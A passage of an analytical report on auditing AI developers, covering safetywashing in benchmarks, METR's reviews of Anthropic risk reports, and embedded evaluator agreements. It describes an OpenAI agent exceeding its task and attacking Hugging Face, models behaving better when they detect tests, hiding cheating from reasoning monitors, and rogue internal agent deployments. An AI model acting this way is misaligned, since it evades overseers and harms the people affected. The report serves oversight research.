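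For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation with general capability was 81%. A company could therefore raise its truthfulness score just by training a larger model, then advertise the gain as progress on safety. About half of the safety tests had this problem. For tests of resistance to jailbreaks, the correlations ran from −28% to −43%, so more capable models tended to do slightly worse. A developer can't expect a larger model to get a good jailbreak score without further work, and in this sense the charge doesn't fit content filters.

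Those models are now old, but later work found further problems with safety tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 81% covered only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates, in which a minor lapse counts the same as a disaster. A test limited to predefined risks would probably not have included agents that use a package server as a message board.

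Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a model can look safe on one test and poor on another. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. It uses a score called F1, which gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

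F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In R-Judge p is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower. Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 on that test, yet on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A weak model can do well on AgentHarm just because it cannot finish the tasks. A developer that can choose which safety scores to publish can therefore look good without misreporting any of them.

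The other meaning of safetywashing concerns motive. It resembles the older charge of ethics-washing, which *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) defines as ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She argues that the company focused on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary harms, and the article lists cases of criminals using Claude for fraud and data theft.

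Those cases show that the safeguards had gaps, but not that Anthropic built the safeguards for appearances, since a sincere company could have set the same priorities. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing, but their correlations can't establish why a company published a score. A better test, based on the definition of ethics-washing, is whether a commitment ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do. Anthropic's refusal of the military work counts in its favour on this test, while its withdrawn promise to pause counts against it.

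### Dismissing good engineering because of its maker

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of rejecting a tool because its developer opposes some regulation or hopes to shape it. A flaw that Mozilla has confirmed in Firefox is real whether or not Anthropic gains from finding it.

A developer's stake in a result should count against it more when readers have to take more on trust. That stake hardly matters for a downloadable filter that anyone can test, but it matters a good deal for OpenAI's statement that its monitor would have caught the July attack. OpenAI chose the records, ran the monitor after improving it with knowledge of the incident, and got a result that makes its own tool look good. But in reporting that result, OpenAI also admitted that it had failed to use the tool, and few companies would invent such a failure. Someone else should repeat the test on new cases. A regulator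 that ignored the monitor altogether would lose one of the few known ways to stop such an attack early.

The same standard applies to critics who campaign for tighter control or sell competing services. Their findings also deserve checking before anyone dismisses them.

### When the tool is part of the decision

A safety tool is harder to separate from a company's decisions when the company's safety framework allows a release because a filter exists. Anthropic's framework, for example, sets a minimum strength for the filters on models that could help with biological weapons, so testing the filter also tests whether Anthropic followed its own rule.

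The test still doesn't show that the rule is good enough. Suppose a new filter cuts the miss rate for harmful requests from 10% to 2%, and the company then releases a model that gives an attacker five times as much help with each request that gets through. The attacker gets as much help on average as before (10% × 1 = 2% × 5), so the public is no safer despite the better filter. An engineer can measure the miss rate, but someone has to decide whether to use the improvement to lower risk or to release a more powerful product.

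A filter can also enforce a disputed policy. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' logs with a commercial AI model, which refused on safety grounds. According to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. The refusal was an error only if the filter should let defenders study attacks, so saying that a filter works requires a judgement about what it should block.

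Monitoring tools raise a different problem, because an alert is useless if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert on June 27, but staff let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants software to shut down such activity automatically. The tool would then enforce the rule, and a tester could check both by triggering an alert and seeing whether the activity stopped. The tester would still need to know who could switch the system off and whether anyone had done so.

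The same piece of software can therefore be part of both engineering and governance, so a company's systems can't all be sorted into one or the other. It is still possible to distinguish what someone measured from what someone decided. In these mixed cases, a bad test result lowers trust more than a good one raises it. A release that depended on the filter is no longer justified if the filter lets through much of what it should block. But even if the filter works, the release may have been a mistake, because the company may have set the limit too high, exempted the wrong customers or ignored a warning about another model.

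## What makes an assessment an audit

Accountants audit a company's finances by reading its records, questioning its staff and reporting what they find in a form that outsiders can rely on. Finding out whether an AI developer ignored a warning about one model takes the same kind of work, because testing a different model's filter won't reveal it. In AI, people have used "audit" more loosely, sometimes for a few weeks of testing under a confidentiality agreement.

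### The parts of an audit

In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The aim is to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit therefore needs a specific claim or practice to examine, criteria set in advance, an examiner with no stake in the result, enough evidence, and a conclusion that others can rely on.

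Suppose a developer says that it tested all 20 models it released last year for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing them. The audit criteria have to define in advance what counts as a test and a release, or the company could later argue that an afternoon of trial prompts was a test. The auditor needs dated results for each model and a list of releases from a source other than the safety team, such as billing records, because a team that forgot to test a model may also have left it off its own list.

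Several other kinds of outside work can supply evidence for an audit but lack one or more of its parts. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score, measures a model but can't show whether the company ran the test before the release or ignored the result. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is better than a benchmark at finding flaws nobody anticipated. A successful attack proves a weakness exists, but a failed one is hard to interpret unless someone decided beforehand how much effort would be enough.

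A consultant may examine the same records as an auditor, but works for the company, which chooses the questions and usually keeps the findings private. Brundage and colleagues want to strictly separate the two jobs, because an auditor who had advised on a safety system would later have to judge their own advice. Certification usually follows an audit. A certifying body decides that a company meets a standard and issues a certificate, which shows the public the decision but not the reasoning. A certificate can also remain in force after the facts it was based on have changed, so Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI developer's certification lapse or drop to a lower level when its systems change materially.

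In a peer review, an expert reads a company's report and judges whether its argument holds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". A reviewer who has only the company's report can spot a bad inference but will have trouble spotting a fact that the company left out.

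An audit may not yet be possible for some questions. Cotra, who works at METR, considers developers' claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify and wants outsiders to concentrate on producing evidence. They would form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for ways to test them, as scientists do. This would be an investigation rather than an audit, because nobody has yet defined the claim or the criteria, but it could help to define both.

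In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR stated that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything, and that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude "audited" because METR had tested them. It called that work informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. With GPT-4, the testers could not train the model further to draw out its abilities, and they never had the final version.

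METR's role has since grown. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now assesses loss-of-control risks inside developers, reviews the developers' own risk reports and tests models, partly to try out arrangements for outside evaluators. It takes no payment for this work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR itself chose to examine the risk that AI agents inside a developer might start operating without permission, and it assessed that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Unlike in 2023, METR now publishes its conclusions and sees a good deal of confidential material. It still lacks an agreed standard for how much evidence a claim such as "the risk is very low" requires.

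### How much confidence a conclusion deserves

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance about a claim. With limited assurance, they make modest checks and report that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. With reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to report that the claim is right in all important respects. Neither is a guarantee, although Brundage and colleagues note that the public tends to believe an audit rules out fraud.

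Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. The dates are their forecasts from January 2026, and the last two dates assume heavy investment.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; selected documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
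| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also some internal model data, sample logs, decision records, past incidents and staff across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, accounts of computing use, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware and training data, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

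At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policy and its documents. They will miss abilities that take skill to draw out and any model the company doesn't mention. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

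AAL-2 auditors draw their conclusions from direct evidence. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they are testing is the one customers use, and ask staff how decisions are really made. This should expose carelessness, hand-picked test results and policies that aren't followed. The auditors could conclude, for example, that they had reproduced the company's tests and that it had followed its release gate for a particular launch. They still assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them and that the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did.

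From AAL-3 upward, audits cover everything the company does. Auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them and track how it uses its computing power. A large training run uses so much computing power that it would be hard to hide from a complete account, so auditors could report that no undisclosed run had exceeded an agreed size. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but not if the company has compromised the monitoring equipment.

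Auditors at AAL-4 assume that the company may be cheating. Several teams work independently, inspect the hardware for tampering and try to defeat their own checks. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would want proof that the other had stayed within a computing limit, based on checks designed to catch attempts to evade it. A wholly new method of evasion could still succeed, as could tampering with chips before they reached the company.

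In the case of the July break-in at Hugging Face, auditors examining ChatGPT at AAL-1 would probably never have learned of the unreleased model that did most of the damage. At AAL-2 they might have learned of it by sampling the right records or interviewing the right engineer. At AAL-3 they would have had access to it from the start.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They also class METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report as one of the first AAL-1 audits, though three of the proposal's many authors worked at METR. METR made weaker claims about its earlier work.

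One weakness of the scheme is that a single label covers both how sure auditors are and how much of the company they have examined. An auditor with complete server logs could be almost certain that a filter was on throughout March and know nothing else about the company. Labeling that finding "AAL-1" would understate its reliability, but a higher label would suggest a much wider examination. A useful audit report would state certainty and scope separately.

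### Four possible opinions

Financial auditors end an audit by giving one of four standard opinions. The table shows how each would apply to a hypothetical claim that a developer tested all 20 of its models before release.

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The claim is right in every important respect | Records show a timely test for all 20 |
| Qualified | The claim is right except for a limited problem, which the auditor describes | The company tested 19 on time and one a week late |
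| Adverse | The claim is wrong in a way that undermines the whole | The company never tested 12 of them |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to give any opinion | The company refuses to hand over the test records |

A gap in the evidence doesn't always lead to a disclaimer. If the company had lost the records for one model, the auditor could give a qualified opinion and name that model.

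The disclaimer is important because a company could otherwise hide bad records by refusing access and ending the audit in silence. A published disclaimer warns readers that records are missing, although they still won't know whether those records were bad. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without good reason. They cite the financial standards on modified opinions, but those standards are milder. Under them, an auditor who lacks evidence qualifies the opinion, declines to give one or resigns. The stricter rule would make refusal less attractive, but it would sometimes punish a company that had a sound security reason, so Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes.

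An auditor can reach a conclusion from evidence that the public can't see. METR could do so in its November assessment because it had seen the material that Anthropic later removed. A disclaimer would have been appropriate only if Anthropic had withheld that material from METR too.

The opinion is also independent of the assurance level, since an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues expect published findings to be mostly favourable, because companies can fix problems before publication. These fixes benefit the public, but a clean opinion on the corrected version can hide how bad the first version was.

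### The May 2026 review

METR's May 2026 review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report shows why a single opinion can be too crude. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any weaker Anthropic model, had very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do researchers' work might speed up dangerous research, including research into still more powerful AI, until people could no longer control it.

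Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, the field Anthropic knew best and used as an early indicator for others, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore based the first claim mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

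METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a survey of 16 people. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, and 11 people chose it at first. Anthropic contacted the other five to clarify their answers. Four then also put the chance below 50%, and the fifth never gave a direct answer.

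Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It told METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". That would be a reason to leave the answer out, but Anthropic counted it as a no. The mistake affected only one answer in 16, but it favoured Anthropic's conclusion, because this person's first reply had pointed towards higher risk. METR rated it a significant issue and proposed saying, more accurately, that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not directly answered.

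Even with the right count, the survey proved little, because the answers would have looked the same whether all fifteen people thought the chance was 1% or 45%. At 45%, Anthropic could hardly have said the model was not close to the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also criticised the way Anthropic ran the survey. The survey's title mentioned the danger level Anthropic was trying to rule out, and a heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could bias the results towards lower risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had been strongly pressured, but it had seen only Anthropic's summaries of those conversations.

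Even honest answers might have been wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR therefore doubted that Anthropic's staff could accurately judge how a model affected their work, especially a model they had hardly used.

The second step of the argument had a gap that no survey could fill. AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that AI research would become dangerous before other fields did. METR thought this likely, but Anthropic had given no evidence for it.

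METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence.

### Right for the wrong reasons

METR thus judged that Anthropic's conclusion was true but that Anthropic had not supported it. The most reassuring evidence in METR's review was that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without a report of a catastrophe. Anthropic could not have had that evidence in February, because a company has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it.

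A poor method can also have a good record. Suppose a company reports "very low risk" for every model, whatever its tests show, and nine of its first ten models are safe. The company will have been right 90% of the time, but its reports will have given no warning about the unsafe one. An auditor has to examine the reasoning to find out whether a method can detect danger, and ask what result would have changed the company's answer. For example, the result of Anthropic's survey would have been the same if fifteen people had each seen a 45% chance.

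The case also shows why an auditor must settle which claim to judge. METR agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on evidence from outside the report, and its view on that claim resembles a clean opinion. Its view on whether the report established this is much closer to an adverse opinion. METR avoided confusing the two by judging each claim separately on the quality of the reasoning, the presentation of the evidence, and whether METR agreed. A press release that mentioned only the agreement would have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about how well the report supported its conclusion.

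METR's review was a peer review rather than a full audit. METR saw some confidential documents and published its reasons, but it wrote its own grading scale because no accepted one existed. It also relied on Anthropic's account of much of the evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not.

### The earlier reviews

METR had judged Anthropic's reports more favorably in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act against people's wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways in which this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and argued that each added little risk. METR agreed on all nine and found the evidence strong enough to support the overall conclusion. Its main objection was that the model might pursue a bad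 goal without writing it down in its reasoning, where a monitor could find it. METR considered this unlikely in a model of such limited ability.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the same danger from Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but said several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

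METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews but relied increasingly on what had happened after release. Improvements in the models are a more likely reason for this than a decline in Anthropic's reports. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to do much damage, but that argument weakens as models improve. The May review concerned a different danger, so the three reviews don't prove that Anthropic's reports were getting worse.

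METR also changed how it handled corrections. In 2025 it published one review, which listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft had listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, many of which Anthropic dealt with before publication. In both 2026 cases, METR published one review of the original report it received and another that took account of Anthropic's corrections, and it advised readers to use the first. In the May case, the second review contained no significant complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer.

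Anthropic's margin for error has since shrunk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it now thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

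## What auditors need to see and be free to publish

METR reached that view after working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. A reader of the public risk report would have had much less evidence. An auditor's conclusions depend on what the developer lets them see, and the public's ability to check those conclusions depends on what the auditor is free to publish.

### Degrees of access

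Stephen Casper and colleagues made the original argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, most outside testers had only black-box access, meaning they could only send a model questions and read its answers. The paper argued that auditors also need access to the model's internals and to records of how the developer built and used it.

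An auditor can prove that a fault exists just by questioning a model. If the model gives correct instructions for growing a dangerous microbe, the auditor knows that it can. Failing to find a fault proves much less. A model may misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase could send millions of questions without using it. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research calls this evaluation awareness and warns that it could let a deceptive model appear harmless.

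An auditor who tests only the public product also can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking it. Testing a version without the filter helps to answer that, and shows what a thief, or a customer with a good jailbreak, could get from the model.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from customers. An auditor who can read it may learn that a model detected a test, or that it recognised it was exceeding its task, as one of OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. But reasoning that shows no misconduct doesn't rule it out, because a model penalised during training for writing about cheating may have learned to cheat without writing about it. The auditor would need the training records to judge how far to trust the text.

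An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to a request make a harmful answer more likely, which finds attacks much faster than guessing. They can train a copy further on a few examples to see whether it shows an ability the model seemed to lack. They can also look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that occurs when it recognises a test, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Apollo Research writes in its summary of the 2024 paper that an auditor who understands why a model behaves well can give stronger assurance than one who has only watched it behave well.

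Researchers still understand only part of what they find inside a large model, so even an auditor with the weights could rarely conclude that the model has no hidden goal. The weights also contain no record of who approved the release or of other models the company may have.

To assess a developer's conduct, auditors need access to its records and staff. Training records can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded a model's bad behaviour. Records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Decision logs show who knew about a failed test and when, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedure.

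For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Existing documents are often the best evidence, because nobody wrote them to satisfy a reviewer. Staff can also give honest answers that are wrong. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

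More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about any model that might covertly work against it. Each claim calls for different evidence:

| Claim | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers | Training data, and records of what the developer rewarded |
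| Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour | The model itself, preferably with its internals |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of all internal use |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt | Raw reasoning, and the monitoring system |

An auditor with the full weights and no logs could say almost nothing about the third claim.

### Why timing matters

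Apollo Research argues that testing only the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a test tied to a release would not have happened.

An earlier test of the model alone might not have been enough either. Apollo points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. OpenAI had a monitoring tool but had not turned it on for the tests that led to the attack. To find that gap, an outsider would have needed a list of the tests under way and the monitors covering each.

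An external evaluator embedded at OpenAI would have had a chance to prevent the attack. They might have taken the warnings of late May and late June more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. They might also have made the same mistake, or objected without having the power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

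Short visits have a similar weakness to late tests. The first warning at OpenAI came about seven weeks before the company traced the attack to its own agents. An evaluator on a six-week visit could have arrived after the first warning or left before the attack.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered four weeks in February and March.

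METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

The terms were better than METR's earlier ones because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still approve or withhold their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Each company could also leave at any point before approving that information, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth developer took part and left because its results were bad.

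METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it said this had made it slower to object to redactions. It said it had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Any auditor should drop a claim it can't defend, but METR's account suggests that claims a company would dislike had to meet a higher standard.

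### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others followed. On September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

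The comparison with banks is only partly apt. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, to talk to staff one-on-one, and to reach the company's board promptly and directly. The signatories would allow redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect security, public safety, privacy, customers' information or critical intellectual property. Some of them run organisations that hope to do this work and would gain from better terms. Still, the conditions are specific enough to compare with what the developers later offered.

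### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR this kind of access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

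OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test the four claims in the table above. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring system again.

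The fourth assessor, Goodfire, is a company that studies how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. The work may be useful, but he is right by the usual distinction between auditors and consultants.

The table compares four of the year's arrangements, including METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which ran from August to October.

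| | Frontier Risk Report | METR on Anthropic's research speed | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk of rogue agents inside four developers | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models might covertly subvert their developer | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Four weeks | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Unreleased models | METR tested them | METR saw data about them but did not use them | Selected models and training checkpoints | At least one, but Transluce can't publish results about it |
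| Publication | Companies could not approve the public report | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Two public reports | Transluce has editorial control |
| Redaction | Companies could remove their non-public information | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
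| What readers learn about redactions | Only those METR considered highly relevant | Whether Anthropic used its right, and whether the findings depended on the missing material | How redactions affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

These arrangements fall roughly between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The evaluators see raw reasoning, internal records or both, but each studies a narrow question for a limited time.

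Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce, which says its own access is not "employee-like", will publish what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The refusals could be one of the more informative parts of its report because they would show the limits OpenAI set on access.

Under unusual terms for staff interviews, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If it found no independent evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions.

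This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and makes Apollo look for documents, which are usually better evidence. But some important facts are rarely written down. If a manager told a tester in the corridor to finish early, an interview might be the only way to find out, and OpenAI would have a reason not to confirm it.

Transluce's main restriction is that it can publish only about released models, although it can test at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. This leaves the public without results on the type of model that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's executives will see them. The same committee hears appeals. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to its contact at the company, then to executives and the committee,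 or directly to the committee if that fails. This partly meets the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on access to the board, but the final decision stays within OpenAI's own organisation.

### What METR found about Anthropic's research

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest example so far of what an auditor can produce with deep access, and of how much of the result can stay hidden.

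According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. It also learned when each model became available to most employees. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment, because an outsider who counts only public launches doesn't know when a model starts helping to build the next one.

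Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included other developers' models the estimate was 1.4. The public figures alone are therefore compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling of the rate.

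METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, then AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1), but METR's estimates are far too uncertain to distinguish that from a doubling.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses a rough doubling of the pace of progress as one sign that AI research has become automated. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below two and that Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

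METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version said "less than two", and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it plausible that the acceleration had already passed two. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference, and METR, which had both, was free to publish it.

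METR was less free to publish its own evidence, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see why the benchmark scores allow a wide range of answers, but not what made most of METR's team settle on about two.

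Anthropic also dropped one part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. That part would have checked how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A similar check at OpenAI could have settled whether it kept its 2023 promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling advanced AI. METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the check, so readers at least know that how Anthropic divides its computing power is still an open question.

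### The case for keeping secrets

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. A list of the bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome might save a competitor months of failed experiments.

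In late November the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about the report and asked about the basis for its redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

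Anthropic does not seem to have used redaction to hide an unwelcome conclusion. It let METR publish the finding that its models were improving about twice as fast, and White wrote that the company broadly agreed. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and nobody outside the arrangement can judge whether each redaction protected a method rivals could copy or a fact the company preferred to keep private.

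A time limit on redactions would help, because information about bottlenecks in October 2026 may be very useful to a competitor that winter but of little use two years later. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for time limits on all developers' redactions, which would let other researchers eventually check METR's judgement against the evidence.

### Technical ways to protect secrets

Developers also worry that outsiders with access will leak or lose what they see, including model weights. Technical measures can address some of this risk.

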